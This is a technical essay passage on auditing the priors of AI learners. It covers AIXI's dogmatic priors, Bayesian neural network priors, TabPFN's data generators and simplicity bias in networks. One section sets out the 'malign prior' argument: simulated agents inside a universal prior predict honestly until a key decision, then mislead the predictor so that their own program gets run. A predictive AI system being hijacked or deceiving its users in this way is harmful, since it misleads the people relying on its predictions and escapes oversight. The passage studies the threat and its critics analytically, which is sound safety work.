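V is the expected reward for obeying, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the same in both rows because ν copies ξ. Deviating earns no reward in the rigged environment and at most 1 in the ordinary one, so its expected reward overall is at most 0.0099. The agent therefore obeys whenever V is more than 0.01.

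If the agent disobeyed once and then received any reward above zero, that would refute ν. But the agent never disobeys, because its prior makes disobedience look disastrous.

The results can be very poor. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets every third bit right, the agent follows it and averages one third per bit, although random guessing would average one half. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids the problem in this task, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

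The rigged environment can work with a weight well below 99%, and the better the agent does by obeying, the lower that weight can be. If obeying is worth 0.9, any weight above 10% is enough, because deviating is then worth less than 0.9 even if it earns the maximum reward in every other environment.

This kind of prior would also pass the test for prior-data conflict that the FDA recommends for clinical trials. In the example with 20 children, the results could contradict the adult prior because the trial measured the quantity the prior described. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI's predictions about the rewards for its own behavior become accurate. Its error concerns only the actions it never takes, so comparing its predictions with its experience would not reveal the problem.

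Reviewers therefore have to look for such a prior before the agent starts to act. A prior predictive check could find it, but only if they also simulate the agent departing from its preferred behavior. If they simulated only the preferred behavior, the rigged environment would look exactly like the ordinary one.

They might instead require the prior's machine to be close to a trusted one, so that each can imitate the other with a short translator. This is a weak safeguard because the translators can be short even when the prior is dogmatic. Leike and Hutter calculate that the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs at most log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, to run the ordinary machine's programs. For ε = 0.01, that is 7 bits. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. The test also requires somebody to choose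 the trusted machine.

### Forced exploration and learning phases

One remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would using its prior alone. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent with an added exploration rule, which Tor Lattimore described in 2013. Its average performance approaches the best achievable from the situations it reaches, whichever universal machine it uses. But it has to try actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by entering a trap it cannot leave, because the best achievable performance inside the trap may be very low.

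Developers could also add a learning phase in which operators choose the agent's actions. One harmless act of disobedience would then rule out the rigged environment in the example. This is an advantage over letting the agent choose its own actions, and it works best where the operators can undo mistakes.

But the operators can refute only the threats they test. The same construction works if ν starts to punish disobedience the day after the learning phase ends, and nothing that happens during the phase would be evidence against that version. A learning phase can reduce what reviewers must check in advance, but not eliminate it.

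### The argument that the prior is "malign"

Someone has to rig the machine to get a dogmatic prior, but in a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal prior could contain hostile hypotheses even if nobody put them there. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

A program's weight depends on its length and not on its running time, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe and still receive a large weight. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by a simple rule. Xu guesses that 16 bytes might be enough for the rule, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading the output. To allow for error, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

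The next premise is that some of these universes would produce intelligent agents with goals. Such agents could discover that their physics is simple and realize that programs simulating their universe therefore have weight in the universal prior. If they cared about other universes, they would have a reason to influence anyone who used the prior for an important decision.

To do so, they would need to control the part of their universe that the program reads as its output. They might arrange matter in a conspicuous pattern, or write to many possible output locations at once. They would also need to work out what data the user of the prior was seeing, perhaps by simulating the user's world. They could then output the correct data up to the crucial decision and a false prediction after it. For example, if the user were asking which computer program to run next, the agents could make their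 own program appear to be the answer.

The last premise is that these programs would have enough weight to matter. An honest program for predicting a camera's readings has to contain the laws of our universe and instructions for finding that camera. The hostile program does not need those instructions, because its agents find the camera themselves. Xu adds that the agents could concentrate on users whose reference machine favors the agents' universe, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and on the one decision in a thousand that is important. Together, these guesses give the hostile program an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

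If all this is right, ordinary testing would not help. The honest and hostile programs make the same predictions until the crucial moment, so no earlier data can distinguish them, just as obedience cannot distinguish the two environments in the dogmatic prior. The limit on the number of mistakes is little reassurance, because it does not restrict when they happen, and one might be enough.

### Objections and replies

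Some objections are fairly easy to answer. One is that a program that predicts well and then turns hostile must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains only the laws of a universe, and the agents living there make the plan, so it needs no instruction to turn hostile. Another objection is that agents with different goals would cancel one another out. But weight falls exponentially with program length, so the simplest inhabited universe might dominate. The agents could also share their influence by lottery, with each of 100 groups acting 1% of the time.

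Michael Cohen raised a more technical problem in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). The agents can study the physics of their universe, but they cannot learn from observation which part of it the program reads as output. In the discussion below the post, Cohen imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could take three forms. The agents, however intelligent, could do no better than guess at random among the 3⁸⁰ (about 10³⁸) possibilities.

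Christiano answers that the honest program has a similar difficulty. Very few output rules would happen to read data from one particular camera that nobody built with the machine in mind. He expects many more to pick up something that a whole civilization had designed to be noticed, such as the highest-energy events in its universe. The agents can also ignore the rules they can't influence. This is a good reply to the claim that the agents could do no better than chance, but it depends on a comparison between two quantities that nobody has measured.

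*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, questions whether agents inside a computer program could both influence a prior and predict its use. They could influence the exact universal prior, but it is uncomputable, so they cannot simulate anyone using it. They could simulate someone using a practical approximation, but such an approximation would probably favor fast programs. A program that has to run a universe for billions of years before it makes a prediction would then do badly, so the agents could not influence the approximation.

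In the comments, one reader answers that people often influence procedures they can't reproduce. For example, an expert on a government panel can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The reader also doubts that all good predictors favor speed, since scientists accept physical theories whose consequences are extremely hard to calculate. The original objection still seems strong when applied to any system that has to answer within a fixed time.

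This suggests using the "speed prior", which penalizes each doubling of a program's running time as much as one extra bit of length. Xu thinks it might reduce the weight of simulated universes but might not remove the problem, because a fast program can still search for and run another program with goals of its own. Xu also suggests choosing the reference machine at random, using historical details that outside agents would need a lot of computation to simulate. This would make it harder for those agents to target the users most favorable to them.

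In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) reports being partly persuaded by that argument. Wyeth used to think that if the prior gave a high probability to being in a simulation, a sensible person should do the same, so there was no error to exploit. But Solomonoff induction treats the predictor as standing outside the world. It does not assume that its data come from a machine's sensors, though any real predictor could take that for granted. A hypothesis about agents who deliberately feed data to decision-makers may therefore get too much credit for explaining that fact.

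Wyeth still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the argument depends on many assumptions. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, and have a great deal of computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and perhaps coordinate with rivals. The hypothesis also loses weight each time the agents might have intervened but didn't.

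Other writers think the argument does not depend on Solomonoff's prior, including Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, and Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's essay. Kosoy argues that the danger applies to any system that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and can reason well enough to estimate what other civilizations would do. Christiano has applied much the same argument to neural networks and proposed a remedy in which humans help judge the prior.

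The argument has no experimental support, and its later premises are much less secure than its first. Its conclusion depends on whether one uncomputable program length exceeds another, perhaps by only a few dozen bits. Changing the reference machine can shift these lengths by more than that, so a universal prior might be malign on one machine and harmless on another, and an auditor could not tell which by reading the definition.

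### Whether the prior's simplicity is objective

Supporters of Solomonoff induction often present it as a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simpler explanations. An objective measure of simplicity might justify the prior without a separate check for each use, but Sterkenburg doubts that such a measure exists.

The dependence on a reference machine is only one reason. The usual definition feeds the machine fair coin tosses, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. Sterkenburg cites a theorem that many other random sources, such as a biased coin, yield exactly the same family of priors. With a biased coin, two programs of the same length can have different weights, so probability is less directly tied to length. Mixing hypotheses with suitable positive weights also produces the whole family, without any reference to program length.

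Eventual success is guaranteed because the prior gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight, not because it favors simple ones. Sterkenburg therefore thinks Occam's razor adds little. A supporter could answer that simplicity determines how soon success comes, since the limit on mistakes is lower for shorter programs. But this brings back the problem of choosing a machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another.

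Any probability distribution corresponds to a code that gives shorter descriptions to more probable things. Every predictor therefore assigns higher probability to things that are simple to describe in some language. An auditor learns little from the claim that a system "favors simple hypotheses" unless the developer also names the language and explains why it suits the task.

Developers cannot solve the problem by building an approximation either. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence that defeats it by always choosing the next bit that the predictor considers less likely, or either bit if the two are equally likely. The predictor never learns the pattern, although a program generates it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument of this kind in 1963. Every approximation that a computer can run therefore fails on some computable sequences, and two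 approximations can fail on different ones. Their predictions need not converge even with unlimited data, so the usual assurance that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run does not apply to them.

Sterkenburg also shows that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, given a suitable choice of machine and limits on computation. Calling a system an approximation to Solomonoff induction is therefore no evidence that its assumptions are good. Sterkenburg advises examining the inductive bias of the actual learner and asking which kinds of data it suits. The same advice applies to recent findings that some neural networks favor compressible functions, which Sterkenburg considers interesting but only a starting point.

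## Priors for neural networks: on the weights, or written as data generators

A reviewer who follows Sterkenburg's advice to examine the bias of an actual learner needs a statement of that bias, which most neural networks lack. Researchers have tried to supply one in two ways. For a Bayesian neural network, they write a probability distribution over the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. For a prior-data fitted network, they write a program that generates artificial datasets, then train the network to make predictions on them.

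A distribution over weights may take only one line, but it is very hard to interpret. A data generator is easier to interpret, though much longer, because it is written in terms of things people recognize, such as causes, noise and missing values.

### A bell curve on every weight

Ordinary training produces a single setting of the weights. A Bayesian neural network keeps many settings and averages their predictions, giving more influence to settings with a higher posterior probability. The usual prior is a separate normal distribution for each weight, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is written p(θ) = N(0, I), where θ is the vector of all the weights.

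It is hard to tell from this formula which functions the network is more likely to compute. Unlike the counts of patients in the children's trial, a single weight has no meaning, because its effect depends on all the others. Different settings of the weights can also give the same function. For example, one can reorder the ten units in a layer in 3,628,800 ways without changing any output.

Effects also multiply from layer to layer. Suppose every layer has 64 units, which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Under the standard prior, each layer multiplies the typical size of the signals by about 5.7, so ten layers multiply it by about 34 million. A classifier with signals that large would be almost certain of its answer to nearly every input before it was trained on any data. Designers can prevent this growth by reducing the variance of the weights in wider layers,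 but someone reading the formula would notice the problem only if they knew to look for it.

### Infinitely wide networks

In 1994 Radford Neal found a case in which one can work out the functions exactly. Take a network with one hidden layer of H units:

f(x) = Σ vⱼ h(wⱼ · x)

Here x is the input, wⱼ is the vector of weights leading into unit j, h is the activation function, and vⱼ is the weight on that unit's output. Let each vⱼ have a mean of zero and a variance of 1/H. The output for any input is then a sum of many small, independent random terms, so its distribution approaches a normal one as H grows, and the outputs for several inputs become jointly normal. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, and its mean and covariance describe it completely. Here the mean is zero, and the covariance between the outputs for inputs x and x′ is the average of h(w ·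 x) h(w · x′).

A reviewer can learn a lot from the covariance. The table gives the correlation between the outputs for two inputs of equal length, for two activation functions. Step units output +1 or −1, and rectified units replace negative signals with zero. Both columns use the same prior on the weights.

| Angle between the inputs | Correlation, step units | Correlation, rectified units |
|---|---|---|
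| 1° | 0.989 | 0.9998 |
| 30° | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.32 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

When the input rotates by one degree, the network's output typically changes by 15% of a standard deviation with step units and by less than 2% with rectified units. So step units favor jagged functions, and rectified units favor smooth ones. A doctor who expects similar patients to have similar risks could choose rectified units on this basis.

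Other researchers later extended the result to deep networks. But real networks have finite width, and the limit leaves out feature learning, one of the main reasons for using a neural network. Neal pointed out that each hidden unit contributes almost nothing in an infinitely wide network of this kind, so individual units do not come to represent useful features of the data.

### A check on an image classifier

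For a realistic network, a reviewer can draw weights from the prior and look at the predictions the network makes with them. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, ran this prior predictive check on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. With a typical draw from the standard prior, the network gave high probability to the same few classes for every picture.

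Few people would defend that as a belief about pictures. But the predictions averaged over 100 draws gave the ten classes almost equal probability, so a reviewer who checked only the average would have thought the prior reasonable. A version of the prior that adjusts the variance to the size of each layer gave similar results, so signals growing from layer to layer were not the whole problem.

### Cold posteriors

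Wenzel and colleagues also found that the full Bayesian method predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. They could improve it by "cooling" the posterior, which means raising it to a power:

p(θ | D)^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A lower temperature counts the data more than once. In the children's trial with a flat prior, a temperature of 1/10 would treat 6 responders out of 20 as 60 out of 200. The posterior standard deviation would fall from 9.7 to 3.2 percentage points without any more children being tested.

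The image classifier improved markedly at temperatures below 1/10 and still did better at 1/10,000 than at 1. A network that classified film reviews did best between about 0.01 and 0.2. If the prior and the model of the data are right, a temperature of 1 should predict best on average, so the finding suggested a mistake in the prior, the model or the calculation.

To test the calculation, the researchers generated artificial data from small networks drawn from the prior, so that a temperature of 1 had to be best. The test confirmed this, and their method agreed closely with a more exact one. They then tried different variances for the prior on ResNet-20, and cold posteriors did better at every value. This advantage also grew as they made networks deeper or wider. The researchers suspected that the prior was the cause but did not rule out others.

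Later work weakened the case against the prior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) reports that Bayesian networks at a temperature of 1 could outperform ordinary training on the same two tasks. It identifies data augmentation as the key reason networks had done better at temperatures below 1. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as mirror images. These copies are not independent observations, so they do not fit easily into Bayes' theorem. Without augmentation, the advantage of lower temperatures disappeared.

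However, that was not the only cause. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with curation (selecting clean examples for a dataset), data augmentation or the prior alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation explains only part of the effect. It also cites evidence that priors adapted to the data reduce the effect in smaller models but increase it in larger ones. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives a more general account, in which the effect always implies that the posterior underfits, or fits the data too loosely. A different prior can correct this in some cases but not in others.

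A cold posterior is therefore a useful sign that some assumption is wrong, but it gives little indication of which one. It also appears only after training, which is too late for a reviewer who wants to approve the prior beforehand.

### Priors set directly on functions

Designers could instead choose the functions first. With a Gaussian process, an analyst can specify how quickly an output should vary with a patient's age, or that a sales pattern should repeat every year, then plot typical functions for an expert to judge. Flam-Shepherd and colleagues (2017) proposed adjusting the prior on a network's weights until its functions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process. Sun and colleagues (2019) trained Bayesian networks against a prior on the functions themselves. Wenzel and colleagues cited both as work to build on.

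These methods make the prior much easier to read, but a computer can compare functions at only a limited number of inputs, so the match may be poor elsewhere. Someone must also specify how outputs for different inputs should be related. This is manageable for age or time of year but much harder for photographs, since two pictures of the same frog can differ in almost every pixel.

Most networks in use are not Bayesian. Their designers draw the starting weights at random, often from a bell curve, and then train a single network. The starting distribution already favors some functions over others, so one might treat it as a written prior. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the starting distribution's influence survives training. They trained small image classifiers from starting weights of 25 sizes. With plain gradient descent, a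 low learning rate and batches of 128 pictures, average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest, although all the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. Training for 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the gap.

With Adam, another common training method, the gap was only 4.3 points, and with a well-tuned version of gradient descent it vanished. The distribution of starting weights can therefore matter a lot or hardly at all, and a reviewer would need to know the full training procedure to tell which.

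### Learning Bayesian prediction from artificial data

A prior-data fitted network, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes its prior from examples. The best-known is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables such as spreadsheets. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, describe the version they published in *Nature*. Its training repeats these steps:

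1. The generator draws the general features of a table, such as its size and difficulty.
2. It draws a set of random rules and uses them to fill the table.
3. It hides one column, the target, in some of the rows.
4. The network reads the rest of the table and gives probabilities for the hidden values.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, −log q, where q is the probability that the network gave to the true value.

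Hollmann and colleagues repeated this on about 130 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics cards. The network is a transformer, the general design most language models use. To use it on real data, the user supplies a table with known and unknown targets, and the network predicts the unknown ones in a single pass without changing its weights.

The children's trial shows why this approximates Bayes' theorem. Suppose a generator draws a response rate from the flat prior, simulates 21 children and hides the last one's result. Among all the simulated trials in which 6 of the first 20 children respond, the last child responds in 7 of every 22, or 31.8%. The average penalty is lowest when the network's answer equals this frequency, so training pushes the answer towards 31.8%, which is the posterior mean given by Bayes' theorem. If the designer changes the generator's prior to Beta(6,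 4), the same training pushes the answer towards 40%.

The network doesn't need a formula for the posterior, so the designer can use any prior that a program can simulate.

### What TabPFN's generator assumes

Every artificial table in the *Nature* version comes from a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and some noise:

zᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of zᵢ, εᵢ)

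Here εᵢ is the noise. The causes form a network of arrows without loops, so an equation's output cannot feed back into it. Some tables combine several unconnected networks, which produces columns unrelated to the target. The rules fᵢ include small neural networks, decision trees and procedures that turn numbers into categories. The generator starts with random values from normal or uniform distributions and adds normally distributed noise at each arrow. In some tables it makes the rows partly dependent on one another.

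People who know the subject can question such assumptions. For instance, the generator deletes values completely at random, so a missing value in an artificial table carries no information. In a hospital, doctors often order a blood test because they are worried about a patient, so a missing result may mean that the patient seemed well. *In-hospital testing of NIVPredict* describes a TabPFN-based tool for which this could matter. The tool predicts how patients with acute respiratory failure will respond to non-invasive breathing support. The network receives a marker for each missing value, so it might learn the pattern from the hospital's own records, but its training tables would not have prepared it to expect one.

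The generator also reflects real data indirectly, because Hollmann and colleagues tried many settings for it and chose those that performed best on a collection of real development datasets, separate from their test sets. An auditor would therefore need to examine that collection as well as the causal rules, just as they would need to examine the tasks behind Rocha and colleagues' learned vocabularies.

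### Results

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 classification and 28 regression datasets, each with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. In classification, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and outperformed methods that had four hours for tuning, although it ran on a graphics card. On a scale where the best method on each dataset scores 1 and the worst scores 0, its default version averaged 0.939, compared with 0.752 for CatBoost, a leading method based on decision trees. TabPFN matched CatBoost's accuracy with half the training data. The researchers expected other methods to do better on larger datasets and on very irregular functions.

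The company Prior Labs has since released several larger versions. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) extended the design to 50,000 rows, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) to a million. *TabPFN-3.5*, published in September 2026, reports first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark, where it beat the best method of the older kind on 96% of test splits. The advantage may be smaller in some fields, since *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* reports that older methods did as well on medical data.

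These results are good evidence that a hand-written generator can produce a useful prior, but weaker evidence of how much the generator itself contributed, because the designers changed the architecture and the training at the same time. One variant of TabPFN-2.5 was also trained further on real data, so not everything it learned came from the generator.

### A prior over languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) used a similar method to give a network a prior over languages. They wrote a Bayesian prior that favors languages with compact rules and sampled many artificial languages from it. They then searched for starting weights from which a network could learn each new language from a few examples. They call the method "inductive bias distillation" because it transfers the written model's assumptions into the weights. The resulting network could learn formal languages from little data, as a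 Bayesian model can, and also aspects of English grammar from ordinary sentences. Griffiths and colleagues use the result to argue that a network can acquire biases towards rules without any built-in machinery for handling symbols.

TabPFN keeps its weights fixed on a new table, but McCoy and Griffiths's network continues to change its weights as it learns, so the written prior describes only that network's starting point. Experiments by Das and colleagues suggest that how much a starting point matters can depend strongly on later training, though they varied only the size of random weights and did not test a distilled prior.

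### What an auditor gains from readable code

Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) describe a rival to TabPFN in *TabICLv2* and have released its data generator and training code. A reviewer can learn things from this code that would be hard to infer from the network. For example, the program discards any table on which a simple tree-based model cannot beat a constant guess, which removed about 35% of the classification tables and 25% of the regression tables in the first stage of training. The prior thus assumes that a table contains a fairly obvious pattern. The filtering helped training, and the assumption is reasonable for most business data, but it could be a poor one for a medical study in which none of the measurements predicts the outcome. A reviewer might therefore test the network on shuffled data to see whether it finds patterns that are not there.

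A written description is less reliable. Hollmann and colleagues describe a setting that makes TabPFN's causal networks denser, but Qu and colleagues state that the same procedure can produce only tree-shaped ones. The difference matters because in a tree, no variable has two direct causes that share an earlier cause. Qu and colleagues also report that they could not test this version's prior in their own system because TabPFN's developers had not released the code.

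In *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior*, Zhao, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared the output of four generators with real benchmark datasets. They ran the released code for two generators and reconstructed the other two from published papers. They left out TabPFN because its generator was unavailable. They produced 1,024 artificial tables from each generator and described each table with 21 numbers, such as the share of missing values and the strength of the relationships between columns. They then counted how many of the real datasets were close to at least one artificial table. This is a prior predictive check that uses real datasets instead of an expert's judgment.

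TabICLv2's generator covered 57.9% of the classification datasets in TabArena, and the reconstructed generator for TabSwift covered none. Depending on how "close" was defined, TabICLv2's figure ranged from 36.8% to 84.2%, but the ranking of the generators stayed the same. The check also showed that none of the four generators produced missing values.

Better coverage generally went with better predictions, but mostly because TabICLv2 led on both. Most of the association disappeared after the researchers subtracted each system's average coverage. A reviewer can therefore use coverage to find gaps in a generator, but not to predict how well the network will do on a particular dataset.

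The architecture also affects what a network learns from a generator. Qu and colleagues trained TabICLv2 on the generator of its predecessor, TabICL, and it did worse than TabICL. Training the older architecture on the new generator did not improve it. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) tries to isolate the generator's contribution by training one small architecture on three priors and examining what each layer has learned.

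### How closely the network follows the generator

Training pushes a network towards the Bayesian answer but does not guarantee that it gets there. One way to check is to look for contradictions among the network's predictions. Suppose a network gives a 30% chance that a patient smokes and a 50% chance that a smoker has high blood pressure. Together, these imply a 15% chance that the patient has both. If the network also gives a 40% chance that the patient has high blood pressure and a 45% chance that someone with high blood pressure smokes, those figures imply an 18% chance of both. No single prior could produce both results. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Klötergens and colleagues, which found that the table-reading networks it tested violate consistency rules of this kind.

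Hollmann and colleagues found related signs in TabPFN. Its predictions depend slightly on the order of the columns, so they shuffle the columns and average several predictions. When they use it to estimate the probability of a whole row, the estimate depends on the order in which they predict the values, so they average over 24 orders. Averaging reduces the inconsistency, but it would be unnecessary if the predictions were exactly Bayesian.

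The default system also sharpens its predictions with a temperature of 0.9, which turns an 80% probability into about 82%. The temperature applies to the predictions and not to a posterior over weights, but the result still differs from what the network learned from the generator. An auditor therefore has to test the complete system that people will use.

For simple generators, an auditor could compare the network's predictions with exact calculations, as in the example with 21 children. No one can calculate the exact answer for TabPFN's full generator, so a wrong prediction could come from the prior or from a failure to learn it. For instance, Prior Labs found that TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapid oscillations, although it generally did well on wave-like data. The company changed the generator's wave functions for TabPFN-3 and reports that this solved the problem. An auditor reading the earlier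 code might have seen that it included such functions, but would have had to test the network to find out how well it had learned them.

### Data the generator would not produce

An exact Bayesian calculation gives a definite answer even for very surprising data, but a trained network may not, because its training included few such cases. Suppose the generator for the children's trial uses the full adult prior, Beta(60, 40). It would produce a group of 20 with no responders about once in 9 million trials, or roughly 15 times in 130 million. Bayes' theorem would give the next child a 50% chance of responding, but the network would have had almost no examples to learn this from. Its answer might be better or worse than 50%, and a reviewer could not tell which from the generator's code.

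TabPFN works outside the range of its training in some respects. The *Nature* version was trained on tables with at most 2,048 training rows and 160 features, but still did well on test datasets with several times as many. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from benchmarks, not from the prior.

Distribution shift is harder to handle, for example when a hospital applies a system to patients from a later year or a new clinic. Prior Labs added artificial tasks with changes over time and other shifts to the training data for TabPFN-3, and tables with separate groups to the data for TabPFN-3.5. TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competing methods on such problems for tables of up to 100,000 rows, but carefully tuned conventional networks still do better on the full benchmark, which includes larger tables.

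This is an advantage of the approach, since developers who discover a weakness can often write the missing situation into the generator. But the TabPFN-3.5 report describes its changes to the generator in a single paragraph, with too little detail for organizations to check which kinds of shift the generator includes. The license does let them test the model's weights on their own data to look for failures.

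Even a complete generator could mislead a reader about the network's purpose. Because TabPFN's artificial tables come from causal models, a reader might expect TabPFN to predict the effect of a treatment. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that existing networks of this type had learned only to predict outcomes. If doctors give breathing support mainly to the sickest patients, such a network could correctly predict that patients who receive it will do badly, but this would not show that the support harms them.

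## Measuring the simplicity bias of neural networks

TabPFN's designers wrote its prior as a program, but most networks have no written prior. Researchers can still estimate the prior of a small network by experiment. They draw its weights at random, record which function it computes, and repeat this many times. The share of draws that give a particular function estimates that function's prior probability. Simple functions often turn up far more frequently than complicated ones. This "simplicity bias" may help explain why networks with more weights than training examples can still predict new data well.

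### From weights to functions

Each setting of the weights makes a network compute one function, and many settings can give the same function. Researchers call this mapping from weights to functions the parameter-function map. The prior probability of a function is the chance that a network with random weights computes it.

A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how uneven the map can be. The unit outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and 0 otherwise, and there are 16 possible functions of two such inputs. If w₁, w₂ and b all come from the standard bell curve, "always 0" and "always 1" each turn up in 27.7% of draws, so more than half of draws give a constant answer, even though nobody designed the unit to favor one. "1 only if both inputs are 1" turns up in 1.5% of draws. "1 if exactly one input is 1" never turns up, because no setting of the weights produces it.

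Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis applied this idea to deep networks in 2018. They found that in networks with rectified units, a function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, whichever distribution they used for the weights. In 2021, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* compared random sampling with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. The two methods gave broadly similar probabilities for the functions that fit the training data.

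*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) points out that earlier researchers could not change the strength of the simplicity bias much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks produced the good predictions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues designed the paper's experiment to vary the strength of the bias.

### The seven-input experiment

The experiment used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units and could compute every one of them. The researchers drew its weights 100 million times.

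A few simple functions appeared again and again. If all the functions were equally likely, the same one would almost certainly never appear twice. For comparison, the researchers plotted Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. Under this law, the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, and the top thousand together have about 8%, although they are only 3 in 10³⁶ of all the functions.

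To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs, with the inputs in a fixed order. They applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind zip files. The measure divides the string from left to right into pieces, each as short as possible without repeating anything that came before. A string of 128 zeros has two pieces, the first zero and the remaining 127, which repeat it. An alternating string of zeros and ones has three, and a typical random string has around twenty. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, the number of pieces is easy to compute.

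The probabilities followed an upper limit of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the Lempel-Ziv complexity and a and b are constants. The formula means that complicated functions must be rare, but it allows a simple function to be rare as well. In the two-input example, "1 if exactly one input is 1" is easy to describe and has a probability of zero.

To weaken the bias, Mingard and colleagues used tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and +1, and increased σ_w, the standard deviation of the random weights. When the weights are small, the network is in the ordered regime, where similar inputs remain similar as they pass through the layers. Larger weights move it into the chaotic regime, where small differences grow from layer to layer until similar inputs give unrelated outputs. In a ten-layer network, the change between regimes is gradual. σ_w has little effect on the bias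 in networks of rectified linear units, because larger weights mostly rescale the output without changing its sign.

The main experiment compared networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. The researchers trained each network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training examples. Across 1,000 random starts, the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer test errors than the one with σ_w = 8 when the target function was simple. Both networks did poorly when the target was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the fitting functions did no better than chance, even on simple targets.

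### Why a strong bias may not be enough

The network with σ_w = 8 still favored simple functions. The researchers estimate that its simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. The network did badly because complicated functions are so numerous that together they can account for nearly all the probability, even when each one is extremely unlikely.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. Suppose that the probability of each one is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The total probability at complexity K is then proportional to

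2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α is 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. If α is 0.8, a complexity of 120 is about a million times as likely as a complexity of 20. The measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat for σ_w = 1 and heavily weighted towards complicated functions for σ_w = 8. In a related test with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, all the solutions had a complexity below about 70 for σ_w = 1 and above about 70 for σ_w = 8.

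A developer could truthfully say that a network gives individual simple functions higher probability, even if the network almost always produces complicated ones. A reviewer therefore needs to see how much of the total probability falls at each level of complexity.

### Predicting what training finds

The researchers then used Bayes' theorem to predict the results of training. If a function is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs, its chance of fitting m random examples is approximately (1 − ε)^m. By this formula, a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 3% chance of fitting 32 examples, and one that is wrong on a single input out of 128 has a 78% chance.

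For each level of complexity, they averaged this chance over the five most accurate functions and multiplied it by the prior:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

The prediction closely matched the complexity of the functions that SGD found, for three target functions and several training set sizes. Averaging over one or fifty functions instead of five made little difference.

This is good evidence that the prior of an untrained network can reveal something about the trained one. But the formula predicts only how complex the learned function will be, and two functions of equal complexity could disagree on every unseen input. Calculating ε also requires the correct answer for every input, which an auditor would rarely have.

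Mingard and colleagues looked for the same pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger starting weights and more layers again led to more errors. When the researchers mislabeled some of the digits, which makes the target more complex, the network with the stronger bias lost much of its advantage. They measured complexity differently in these tests, by estimating how densely the boundaries between classes are packed. They could not calculate the likelihoods for networks of this size, so these results show a similar trend but do not test the formula.

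### Objections to the experiment

*Nature Communications* published the referees' reports and the replies in a *Peer Review File*. One referee opposed publication throughout, calling a ten-layer network with seven inputs "extremely unrealistic" and suggesting a title that limited the claim to that network. The researchers replied that physicists learned a lot about magnets from the Ising model, a highly simplified grid of interacting particles. They also added a test with 128 inputs, in which an ordinary network generalized on simple functions but not on complex ones. A network with slightly larger starting weights did not generalize at all.

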